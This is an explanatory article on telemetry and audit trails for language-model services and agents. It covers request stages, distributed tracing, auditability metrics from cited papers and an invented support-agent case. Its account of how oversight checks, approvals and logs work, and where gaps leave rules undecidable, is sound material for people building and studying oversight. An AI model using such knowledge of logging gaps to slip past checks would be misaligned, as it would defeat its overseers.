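# Telemetry and audit trails for AI requests, from intake to delivery or refusal

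## What happens to a request, and what telemetry records of it

Telemetry is the data a computer system emits about its own work as it runs. An audit trail is a chronological, protected record from which a third party can establish what happened and whether it followed policy. Both are older than AI. The operator of a web shop uses telemetry to find out why a page loads slowly, and a bank keeps an audit trail of its transfers. Services built on large language models (programs that produce text in reply to a prompt) need both because their outputs vary from one run to the next and depend on context. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, points out that this makes the outputs hard to predict by inspecting the model or the prompt. Reading the code won't show what such a service did on a particular day either, so its activity has to be recorded as it happens.

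The need is greater when the service is an agent, meaning the model acts through tools, often over many steps. An agent can look up accounts, send email or make payments, and nobody can retract an email that has disclosed the wrong person's data.

### An invented example

The company and people in this example are invented, but its outline follows a scenario in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

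An energy supplier runs a support agent in its website's chat window. At 10:02 one morning, Marian Hobbs, a customer, signs in and asks the agent to email her account history. The service searches the customer database for "M. Hobbs" and finds her record and that of Malcolm Hobbs, who is no relation. The model's first draft lists payments from both. A check on outgoing email detects an account number that is not hers and blocks the draft. The model writes a second draft with only her payments. Company policy requires a person to approve any email that contains account data, so the draft waits until Joan Pell, a supervisor, approves it. The email goes out at 10:09.

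At 11:30 Keith Lowry, signed in to his own account, asks for the account history of a stranger, Edith Crane. The model proposes to look up her account. A check blocks the lookup because the account is not his, and the agent tells him it cannot help. This is a refusal, meaning any outcome in which the service withholds the requested content or action, whether the model declines or a check blocks it.

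### The stages of a request

Accounts differ in how finely they divide the path from request to reply, but seven stages are enough for most purposes. At each stage, the service can capture some information that is unavailable at any other.

1. Intake and identification. The service receives the message and establishes who sent it. This is the place to capture the message as the user typed it, before any later step rewrites it, and the means by which the sender proved an identity. Here the supplier can record that Marian Hobbs had signed in, and that the request did not come from somebody who merely typed her name.

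2. Assembly of the context. A model works only from the text that the service puts in front of it: standing instructions, the conversation so far, a list of available tools, and whatever documents or records the service retrieves. The finished prompt contains two payment histories. Only the assembly step holds the search that fetched them, and any results that the service discarded on the way.

3. Input policy evaluation. In a policy evaluation a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), a language model or a person decides whether something may proceed. At this stage the something is the user's message, which the check can allow, alter or reject. The information peculiar to it is which version of which policy ran and how close the message came to the threshold. Both invented requests pass, since neither is abusive and neither tries to override the agent's instructions.

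4. Model call. The service sends the context to the model and receives text, a proposed action or both. The exact model version, its settings and its unedited output belong to this stage, as does the count of tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure use. A provider is the organisation that supplies the model; the deployer, here the energy company, uses it in its own service. Where the model runs on the provider's machines, the deployer can record only what the provider sends back.

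5. Policy evaluation of proposed actions. Before a tool runs, the service compares the proposed action, with its exact recipient and contents, against what this user and this agent may do. Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that Nian and colleagues describe, returns one of three decisions: allow, block, or pending, in which case a person decides. Actions that never happened leave their evidence at this stage, among them the email with Malcolm Hobbs's payments and the lookup of Edith Crane's account. So does Joan Pell's approval.

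6. Output check. The service inspects the reply before the user reads it, and may edit or block it. If it edits, this is the one point at which the model's wording and the user's version exist side by side.

7. Delivery or refusal. Something leaves the service, or the service withholds it. The mail server's acceptance of a message for a particular address is evidence of delivery. The model's own statement that it has sent an email is not.

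Requests seldom follow this list in order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the path into eight stages and note that execution can loop among the model, its outside sources of information and its tools. The Hobbs request involves three model calls, two for the drafts and one for the chat message telling her that her history is on its way. The email goes out before the output check runs on that chat message.

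The order varies between products too. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, NeMo Guardrails, a library of such checks, checks the user's message first and then checks retrieved documents before they enter the prompt, so assembly and input evaluation interleave. TrueFoundry, a vendor of software that sits between applications and models, runs the input check at the same time as the model call and cancels the call if the check fails. A request that fails the input check may therefore have already reached the model, which an investigator could not tell from the order of the list.

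A stage of checking can also be missing. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, place controls at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output (the two tool points are still in preview). An agent's own set of controls replaces that of its underlying model. If the agent's controls cover violent content in the input and output but not in tool calls, Foundry does not scan the tool calls for violent content. If the service records only blocks, a record with no block at that stage could mean either that a check passed the action or that no check ran.

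### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering, where OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing telemetry, has standardized much of the usage. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from some component, which may not be connected to any particular user's request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or the count of blocked emails per hour. The Hobbs request would raise that count by one, but the metric would include no other details about it.

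A span is the record of one timed operation, with a start, an end, descriptive fields called attributes, and usually a parent span. A trace is the set of all spans for one request, joined by a shared identifier. Its first span, the root, covers the whole request, and the others sit beneath it. The root span for Marian Hobbs's request might open at 10:02:11 and close at 10:09:44. The spans beneath it would cover the database search, the input check, the three model calls, the two checks on outgoing email, the sending of the email and the output check. The second check on outgoing email would last more than seven minutes because it includes the wait for Joan Pell.

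A bare log message lacks duration and hierarchy. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation, nobody can tell from a single event how it relates to the others.

### What a bare log would reveal

Suppose the supplier had none of this structure and recorded only the prompt, response, time and token count of each model call. The log for the two requests would have five lines, abridged here.

| Time | Prompt | Response | Tokens in / out |
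|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | Request for account history by email, with two payment histories | Draft email with payments from both histories | 2,910 / 640 |
| 10:02:21 | The same, the first draft, and an instruction to use one account only | Draft email with payments from one history | 3,580 / 410 |
| 10:09:42 | The same, the second draft, and the note "email tool: done" | Message that the history is on its way | 4,020 / 30 |
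| 11:30:05 | Request for Edith Crane's account history | Proposal to look up her account | 1,150 / 45 |
| 11:30:07 | The same, the proposal, and the note "lookup unavailable" | Short apology | 1,210 / 38 |

This helps an engineer with some things, such as working out what the calls cost and seeing that the model mixed two customers' payments.

Suppose Malcolm Hobbs complains that the company has leaked his data. The first line looks like proof, because nothing in the log shows that the draft was never sent. The instruction in the second line suggests an objection to the draft, but a policy check, a supervisor or an automatic retry could equally have added it. The seven-minute gap before the third line might be an approval or a slow mail server. Neither Joan Pell nor the address the email went to appears in the log. Nian and colleagues likewise point out that in their own scenario, without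 a record of the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy.

The log of the Lowry request is less informative. "Lookup unavailable" would also appear if the database had been down, so the log does not establish that any policy was applied. It also does not identify the person who asked, who might have been Edith Crane, and she is entitled to her own history. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether the service followed its access rule. A compliance question is called undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to answer it.

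An alarm on failures would not have caught the refusal either. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, with the standard HTTP status code for success and a separate field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping.

Commercial logs can record more than the invented one and still have the same gaps. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the log of model calls in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Each entry holds the request and response bodies, the token counts, a request identifier, the model and the AWS identity that made the call. For a support agent, that identity would normally belong to the company's software and not to Marian Hobbs, although the company can add its own tags. AWS lists no field for a policy decision or a human approval. The log is off by default and covers calls through only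 one of Bedrock's endpoints. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that a different log can record evaluations by Bedrock's guardrails, but only if the customer configures it to do so.

### How an audit trail differs from debugging telemetry

Engineers collect most AI telemetry to repair and improve a service. *AI Trust OS* says that platforms such as LangSmith and Datadog capture traces, token use, response times and, in some configurations, inputs and outputs for performance monitoring, debugging and quality assurance. The same data has some value for oversight. *AI Trust OS* argues that it provides a more complete and current inventory of a company's AI systems than any list maintained by hand. However, an inventory showing that a support agent exists and is busy does not show whether the agent obeyed the rule on account data at 10:02.

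An audit trail has to support that second kind of finding. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines an audit trail as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events "from inception to results". The glossary of ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, includes attempted as well as completed accesses, so by that definition the blocked lookup of Edith Crane's account belongs in the trail along with the email that went out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that approvals and waivers should be separate entries, with their reasons, rather than left in somebody's email. The trail it describes follows a model through training, release and updates, while the supplier's would follow individual requests. An investigator would need both to find out whether anyone had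 approved the model version that wrote the first draft.

Telemetry can be sampled, but an audit trail needs to be complete. A team hunting a slow database query can keep one trace in a hundred and lose little, since a fault that matters will recur. An audit trail that kept one request in a hundred would very probably lack the only one that Malcolm Hobbs cares about. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for infrastructure and the software that runs on it, separates audit logs from ordinary application logs because audit logs are usually kept for a long time and the software provider must guarantee that every record arrives. Its documentation says that OpenTelemetry still lacks such delivery guarantees and standard conventions for audit logs, and that work is under way with the OpenTelemetry community to add both.

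How much protection a record needs depends on who might want to change it. Engineers rarely have a motive to falsify a response time, and they often need to delete or reformat their data. A record that may show the company to be at fault needs stronger protection, because someone there may want to alter it. ApeiroRA recommends storage that can be written once and read any number of times, and TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, would allow no change except adding attachments.

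The readers also differ. The engineer who debugs the support agent probably helped build it and can fill a gap from memory. An investigator, compliance officer or regulator may read the record months later, without access to the code or the people who wrote it, so the record has to include the reason for a block in terms an outsider can understand.

Even a good audit trail establishes only the order of events, not that one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues state. In the Hobbs case, it would show that the search returned Malcolm Hobbs's record before the model wrote a draft with his payments in it. A person would still have to determine whether the search was at fault, rather than the standing instructions or the model, perhaps by running the request again with a corrected search.

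## Deciding which questions the record must answer

Malcolm Hobbs's complaint raises three questions: whether the agent emailed his payments to somebody else, whether it broke company policy, and who was responsible. A designer can start from questions like these and work out which fields each stage must emit. The supplier's bare log instead contains whatever was easy to capture in each model call.

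Nian and colleagues work backwards from the finding an auditor wants to reach about an action. They divide this finding into five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, a verdict under a stated policy, the person or component responsible, and the protection on the supporting records. Each part depends on one condition that the record must meet.

### Five conditions and their metrics

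| Condition | Auditor's question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity: the average share of needed fields present for the actions that do appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Phase coverage: the share of phases that appear in the record. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
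| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether it complied? | Share of decidable policies. Detection latency: the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Chain depth: the average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a scale of four levels. Verification cost: the time needed to check the whole record |

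The metrics come in pairs because a record can do well on one and badly on the other. A log line that reads "email tool called" counts towards action coverage but doesn't show what was sent or to whom. Similarly, suppose the supplier divides the handling of Marian Hobbs's email into search, first draft, block, second draft, approval and sending, and its record omits the approval. Phase coverage is five sixths, but the gap burden is more than seven minutes of a request that took seven and a half.

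Attributing the email means tracing it from the mail tool through the agent to Marian Hobbs. If the log records only the tool and the company's software account, one of the three links is missing, and the action counts as unattributed.

The integrity scale runs from no protection, through records that nobody can delete or reorder, to hash chains (in which each record holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before) and then digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation of the other four conditions, because a record can appear to satisfy all four even if somebody has altered it.

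Under the framework, an execution is auditable if seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds that the deployer sets. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, are left out because they measure how laborious an audit is, rather than whether one is possible. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds and no formal proof that five conditions are enough. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a pass-or-fail test.

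### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". When an auditor evaluates such a rule against a record, the result is comply, violate or undecidable. Their proposition is that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every recorded step that bears on the rule, however many other events the record contains.

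The supplier's rule forbids sending any email with customer data without prior approval. If the service logs every email in full but never logs approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed. The log would be the same whether Joan Pell approved the second draft and the email went out at 10:09, or a software fault released the draft at 10:09 without approval.

Anyone working from the log alone must therefore reach the same verdict for both versions. "Comply" would be wrong for the second and "violate" for the first, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". Logging extra events, such as database timings or the full text of every prompt, would help only if one of them differed between the two versions. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a sequel to the framework, Zhao (2026) proves the general result for any two histories that leave the same records.

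Nian and colleagues concede that the proposition is not deep, and it follows almost directly from what "required field" means. It matters because several rules can depend on the same field. Without approvals in the log, the supplier also cannot check a rule that a supervisor must approve large refunds, or a rule that nobody may approve their own request. If the supplier logged another ten thousand emails in the same way, those cases would be undecidable too.

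The idea is older than AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each elementary fact in a log as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest to be checked when more information arrives.

This approach also handles rules with alternatives, which a fixed list of required fields does not. In one of their examples, a hospital may send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Once the log shows consent, it doesn't need to show the recipient's role. The supplier's rule has the same structure, because an email complies if it contains no customer data or if a person approved it first. An approved email complies even if the record lacks a field for customer data. The designer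 still needs that field, since without it the record can't show whether an unapproved email complies. The fixed list is a sound test of a schema, but it can be too strict when applied to a single email.

### The support agent under two schemas

The calculation below uses five policy-relevant actions from the two invented requests, and four fields that a reader would need to reconstruct each action. Under the thin schema, the service writes one line for every database search and tool call, attempted or completed. Each line holds a request identifier, the time, the tool's name and either "ok" or "failed". Under the full schema, the service records every field in the table, plus the signed-in customer and the account numbers in each email.

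| Action | Fields needed | Present, thin | Present, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "M. Hobbs" | Tool, time, search term, accounts returned | 2 | 4 |
| First email, blocked | Tool, time, recipient and contents, outcome | 2 | 4 |
| Joan Pell's approval | Approver, time, recipient and contents approved, decision | 0 | 4 |
| Second email, sent | Tool, time, recipient and contents, outcome | 3 | 4 |
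| Lookup of Edith Crane's account, blocked | Tool, time, account requested, outcome | 2 | 4 |

"Ok" is an adequate record of the outcome for the email that went out, but "failed" is not adequate for a blocked action, because the service would write the same word if the tool had crashed.

The thin schema records four of the five actions, so action coverage is 4/5, or 0.80. Record fidelity is averaged over only those four, which gives (2/4 + 2/4 + 3/4 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 0.56. The missing approval therefore lowers coverage but does not affect fidelity. Under the full schema, both metrics are 1.

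For the share of decidable policies, assume that the supplier has four rules.

| Rule | Thin schema | Full schema |
|---|---|---|
| No email with customer data without prior approval | Undecidable | Comply |
| An email may contain only the signed-in customer's account data | Undecidable | Comply |
| The service may retrieve only the signed-in customer's account | Undecidable | Violate |
| No more than ten tool calls per request | Comply | Comply |

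The share is 1/4 under the thin schema and 4/4 under the full one. A policy can be decidable even when the service broke it, as with the third rule. The full record shows that the search returned Malcolm Hobbs's account in response to a request from Marian Hobbs, which is a violation even though his payments never left the company.

If the full schema loses only one field, the recipient and contents that Joan Pell approved, the record still shows that she approved something at 10:09. Action coverage remains 1, and record fidelity falls only to (4 × 1 + 3/4) ÷ 5 = 0.95. But the first rule becomes undecidable, because she might have approved a different draft, and the share of decidable policies drops to 3/4. A supplier that reported only coverage and fidelity would therefore get nearly perfect scores even though it could not check the rule it cares about most.

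The share of decidable policies can also mislead, because it depends on which rules the deployer lists. Adding ten trivial limits on tool calls would raise it. A company with no structural policies scores 1 by the paper's convention.

Real rules are also harder to check than these four. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on transmitting information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health-information law. They estimated that a program could settle every elementary condition in only 17 of them, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Many of the remaining conditions depend on judgement, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious. Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. For such rules, the record can at best preserve the material a person needs to decide.

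### A scan of six open-source projects

To see how far public agent software is from meeting the five conditions, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them (44%) critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Tool misuse accounted for 64% of all findings, mostly tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

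*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads code and configuration files without running the agent. The scanner looks for exposed passwords and keys, excessive permissions, and routes by which untrusted text can reach a dangerous operation.

Nian and colleagues argue that auditability requires security. If an attacker can make a tool run arbitrary commands, the records of what the tool did cannot be trusted, and if agents do not authenticate one another, nobody can reliably assign responsibility among them. They acknowledge that their scan did not measure auditability directly, and they call its result a lower bound.

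The proxy is weak because a support agent could have an unsafe email tool and still log the full arguments of every call, while another could pass the scan with no findings and keep no log. The scan did not compute action coverage, fidelity or any of the other metrics for the six projects.

The findings are also unconfirmed. The tool found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in its own benchmark, with six false alarms, but it has done worse on larger codebases. Nian and colleagues also scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, and automated triage classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. They describe no such triage for the 617. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, compared the scanner with their own tool on two other agents. Manual inspection confirmed none of the scanner's findings in one agent and three in the other.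 The 617 findings are evidence that insecure tool code is common in open-source agents, but they reveal little about the state of those agents' records, and the scan did not cover commercial systems.

### Objections and replies

Nian and colleagues answer four objections to making auditability a design requirement. One is that existing observability tools, which trace and display what a system is doing, are enough. They reply that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names without showing approvals, data categories or the caller's identity, and without protecting the record against alteration. Their evidence about these tools comes from AgentOps, a 2024 survey of 17 of them, so particular products may have improved since. The supplier's bare log illustrates the general point, though an engineer could add the missing fields to an ordinary trace.

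A second objection is that blocking harmful actions matters more than explaining them afterwards. Blocking did protect Malcolm Hobbs, which no later audit could have done. According to the paper, the two work together. Somebody may have to justify a block, and an investigator needs the trace of an action that the check wrongly allowed. The component that intercepts an action already has the action's arguments and the policy result, so it can record both, which added milliseconds of delay in the paper's tests.

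Others expect better alignment, meaning training that makes models behave as intended, to reduce the need for audits. Nian and colleagues respond that many failures come from tools, outside services, software updates and human approvals. In the Hobbs case, the search returned the wrong account before the model wrote anything. A better model might have noticed the second customer, which would have left less to explain, but the trail would still have been the only way to show that the model had noticed.

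The objection about cost and privacy is the hardest to dismiss. A record with the full contents of every email is a second copy of the customers' data, which somebody can steal or misuse. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, limiting the schema to what the policies need, redacting, encrypting, and storing fingerprints in place of contents, but they admit that they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Their reply shows that the cost and the privacy risk can be reduced, but not that they will always be acceptable. A designer who works backwards from questions can at least drop any field that no policy or foreseeable investigation needs.

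### From questions to fields

The procedure has four steps.

**1. Listing the policies.** Each policy should be written so that two people would check it in the same way. Zhao requires a claim about an agent to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version is that every email the agent sent outside the firm in March with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7. This is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. The list should also include questions that investigators will ask even where no policy applies, such as who received a particular message.

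**2. Fields that each policy needs.** Comparing two histories that should receive different verdicts under a rule shows which facts the record must include. The rule on customer data must distinguish approval before sending from approval after sending, so it needs the times of both events. It must also distinguish approval of the draft that was sent from approval of another draft, so it needs the recipient and contents that were approved.

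Published schemas can help catch omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes eight fields for each action, including the proposed tool and its arguments, the policy verdict and version, the approver and the prompt shown to that person, the observed outcome, and fingerprints of the code that ran. It excludes the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns.

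Comparing the finished code with the list also helps catch fields omitted during implementation. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) derives logging tasks from the goal of accountability, including one to log tool calls with their parameters. However, the entry its sample code writes before each call contains the time, session, function name and phase, but no parameters.

**3. Assign each field to the stage that knows it.** For the support agent's four rules, the assignment would be as follows.

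| Field | Stage |
|---|---|
| Request identifier; signed-in customer | Intake and identification |
| Search term; accounts returned | Assembly of the context |
| Proposed tool; recipient and contents, or account requested; account numbers found in the email | Policy evaluation of proposed actions |
| Policy version; result; reason | Policy evaluation of proposed actions |
| Approver; time; decision; recipient and contents approved | Policy evaluation of proposed actions |
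| Recipient and contents sent; time of the mail server's acceptance | Delivery or refusal |

Within a stage, it also matters which component writes the field. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of one email, but the server that issues permissions held no permission for that email. Policy P-7 requires one, so the email violated the policy. The approval field should therefore come from the system that grants approvals, not from the agent that needs them.

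**4. Testing for undecidable cases.** A team can run sample requests through the service, including ones in which a check passes, a check blocks, a supervisor refuses and an approval never arrives. It can then evaluate every policy on the resulting records, with "undecidable" as a permitted answer. Repeating the evaluation with one field deleted at a time shows which rules depend on each field. Zhao proposes a similar trial, with planted violations and deliberately damaged records, but has not yet run one.

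If the record contains no approval, either nobody gave one or the service may have failed to log it. Zhao would count a missing approval as a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the period. In one of the example's cases, the permission server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so the result for that email is undecidable. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The support agent could write one entry when it asks for approval and another when the request is granted, refused or expires. An opening entry with no closing one would then point to a fault in the record. For each undecidable result, the designer identifies a field or marker to add, then returns to step 3 to decide which stage should write it.

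## Linking the records of every stage to one request

To check whether the supplier's rule on customer data was followed, an investigator needs facts from the outgoing email check, the system in which Joan Pell approves drafts, and the mail service. Each keeps its own records, perhaps on its own machine, while handling other customers' requests. Matching these records by time and customer name fails when one customer receives two emails within a minute. Distributed tracing links the records by attaching an identifier to each request and passing it from service to service.

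### Trace identifiers, span identifiers and parent links

Tracing works in five steps.

1. The first service to receive the request generates a random trace identifier and opens the root span, which has its own span identifier and no parent.
2. For each operation inside that service, the tracing library opens another span. It copies the trace identifier, generates a new span identifier and stores the identifier of the enclosing span as the parent.
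3. Before the service calls another service, the library writes the trace identifier and the current span's identifier into a header of the outgoing message.
4. The receiving service reads the header. Its own span takes the same trace identifier and has the sender's span as its parent.
5. Each service sends its finished spans to a common store, independently of the others. The store groups them by trace identifier and rebuilds the tree from the parent links.

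Three of the spans for Marian Hobbs's email might have these identifiers.

| Span | Written by | Span identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Support agent | 5e0c63257de34c92 | None |
| Send the email | Support agent | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | 5e0c63257de34c92 |
| Accept the message | Mail service | 8d3a1f09b27c4e65 | 00f067aa0ba902b7 |

All three share one trace identifier. It stays the same across services, while the parent identifier changes at each hop, according to http.dev, a reference site for web developers.

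A tracing library normally exports a span only when the span ends. The second check on outgoing email would be missing from the store during the seven-minute wait for Joan Pell, and if the machine restarted at 10:05, the span would never arrive. The service therefore has to send the opening entry for an approval immediately, as a separate event.

The design goes back to a Google system that Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues described in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010). The system built trees of spans this way, using tracing code in Google's shared libraries so that most developers did not have to add any themselves.

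### One header, field by field

Services from different makers can join the same trace only if they agree on the header. Google (2019) explained that requests also pass through components that developers don't control, such as load balancers and network hardware. It helped to draft a common header and took the work to the W3C, which sets standards for the web. The resulting standard is called Trace Context, and its main header is `traceparent`. Suppose the support agent sends the mail service this one, an example from a guide by Dash0, a monitoring vendor:

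`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate the four fields.

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the header format |
| Trace identifier | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The request as a whole: 16 bytes, written as 32 hexadecimal digits |
| Parent identifier | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The sender's current span: 8 bytes, written as 16 digits |
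| Trace flags | 01 | Eight on-off settings. The last one is on, which means that the sender may have recorded this trace |

The draft of W3C's *Trace Context Level 3* still uses version 00 of the `traceparent` header and forbids version ff. An all-zero identifier is also invalid, according to yangbancode's *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation of one library that reads and writes the header. The name of the third field, `parent-id`, can confuse people because the field contains the sender's own span identifier. The name fits because that span becomes the parent of whatever the receiver does next.

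A second header, `tracestate`, can carry data specific to one vendor's tools. Neither header contains a customer's name, a time or a policy result, so those facts have to be in the spans.

Many services follow the sender's setting of the last flag, so a value of 00 near the start of a request can leave every later stage without spans. The supplier should record its approvals and blocks in the audit trail whatever the flag's value.

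The header also doesn't authenticate its sender. If the supplier's website accepted trace identifiers from browsers, Keith Lowry could copy one from another customer's request, and his spans would appear in that customer's trace. A public service can avoid this by starting its own trace at intake and recording any outside identifier only as an attribute.

### Queues, retries and work that outlasts the request

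When one service calls another directly, it usually waits for the reply, so the second service's span fits inside the first's. Many systems instead put a message on a queue, and a worker process picks it up when free. If the supplier sent approved emails this way, the support agent would have to store the `traceparent` value in the message, since it has no direct connection to the worker. Without that value, the worker would start a new trace that isn't linked to the customer's request.

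Many queues deliver each message at least once, so they sometimes deliver it twice. Suppose a worker sends Marian Hobbs's email and crashes before confirming that it finished. The queue gives the message to a second worker, which sends the email again. The trace contains two sending spans with the same parent, and a reader can't tell whether the service was supposed to send one email or two.

An idempotency key solves both problems. The service generates this unique value once for each intended action and includes it with every attempt. The mail service stores the keys it has handled, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier result without sending the email again. In the trail, each attempt has its own span and number, and the shared key identifies them as attempts at one action.

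Each key should identify one action rather than the whole request. Marian Hobbs's request led to two drafts with different contents, so each draft needs its own key. If they shared a key, an approval filed under it could seem to cover either draft.

Some work also outlasts the request. If Joan Pell had approved the draft the next morning, the chat would have ended long before, and an overnight restart could have destroyed any open span. To avoid losing the span, the service can close the first trace when it queues the draft, start a second when the approval arrives, and connect the two with a span link. A span link is a reference from one span to another, by trace and span identifier, that does not make either one the other's parent.

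Links also help when one message causes many. If a manager asks the agent to notify 10,000 customers of a price change, a single trace would be too large to read, so the service can start one trace per customer and link each to the manager's request. Links also help in the reverse case, when a worker collects fifty approved emails and hands them over in one batch. The batch span can have only one parent, so the worker can link it to each email's trace instead.

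The later span usually holds the link, because the earlier one has already ended. An investigator who opened Marian Hobbs's original trace would therefore not see the next morning's email, and would have to search for links pointing back to that trace. Copying the original request identifier onto every later trace as an ordinary attribute makes that search much easier.

### Clock error and sequence numbers

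The supplier's rule requires approval before an email goes out, so checking compliance depends on the order of events. Each machine stamps its records with its own clock, and clocks drift. Suppose Joan Pell approves the draft at 10:09:38 and the mail service accepts it at 10:09:40, but the mail service's clock is four seconds slow, so it records the time as 10:09:36. A program that compared the two timestamps would wrongly count a violation, because the email would appear to have gone out two seconds before the approval.

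If each clock can be wrong by up to *e* seconds, timestamps from two machines establish the order of two events only when they differ by more than 2*e*. With errors of up to four seconds, the supplier could not tell which of two events came first if their timestamps were less than eight seconds apart. Synchronizing the clocks reduces *e* but doesn't eliminate it. Durations are more reliable, provided the same machine records the start and end with a timer that ignores clock corrections.

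Sequence numbers show the order of records without relying on clocks. If the approval system numbers its records 40, 41 and 42, their order is certain even if somebody resets the clock in between. A gap in the numbers can also reveal a lost record. A simple counter cannot order records from different systems, but Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) describes one that partly can. Each system numbers a new record one higher than the largest number it has used or received. Suppose the approval is record 42 and the message to the mail service includes that number. If the mail service's own counter is at 17, its next record is max(17, 42) + 1 = 43.

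Under this rule, if one event led to another through a chain of messages, the first always has the lower number. A lower number doesn't show that one event led to another, since unrelated events are numbered too. For the rule on approvals, the supplier could more simply have the mail tool record the identifier of the approval it relied on. If the approval system generates that identifier at random when Joan Pell approves, the mail tool cannot have had it earlier.

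### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Shared identifiers join the records, but searching across them also requires shared field names. If one team calls a field "model" and another calls it "llm_name", a search using either name misses the other team's calls. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names for spans and attributes. The conventions for generative AI cover calls to models, agents and tools, with extra pages for particular providers and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

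| Kind of span | Operation name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `chat`, `generate_content` and others | Provider, model requested, model that replied, response identifier, settings, reasons for stopping, token counts |
| Agent | `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| Workflow | `invoke_workflow` | Workflow name, such as a customer support pipeline |
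| Tool | `execute_tool` | Tool name and type, call identifier, arguments, result |
| Retrieval | `retrieval` | Data source, search text, documents returned |

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how spans fit together in a coding assistant. An `invoke_agent` span is at the top, with a `chat` span beneath it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

A span can follow the conventions and still contain very little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two attributes on every model call, the operation and the provider. Others, such as the requested model, are required when available, and the model that replied is only recommended. The provider's name may be wrong, because several companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the tracing library records the most likely provider. For an audit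 trail, the supplier should make the model that replied and the response identifier required in its own schema.

The conventions also define events and metrics, including the duration of model calls and the number of tokens they use. One event can hold the details of a model call separately from the trace, and another holds the result of an evaluation, such as a relevance score. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, earlier versions produced an event for every message. Long conversations generated so many events that people had trouble searching and matching them, and the project changed the design.

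A library that follows the defaults records model names, token counts and durations. It records prompts, replies and tool arguments only if someone opts in, because these can contain sensitive data. The supplier's default trace would show that the agent called the email tool at 10:09, but not the recipient or contents, so nobody could use it to check whether the agent followed the rule on customer data. The supplier needs to record those two fields in some protected form, even if for privacy reasons it doesn't store whole prompts.

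### The status of the conventions

Published accounts disagree on whether the conventions are finished. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed their status as "Development", the project's label for work that may still change. The notice that later replaced that page, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository and does not mention a stable version. Business Tech Navigator, a website, describes the conventions as stable since June 2026, but neither OpenTelemetry page supports this.

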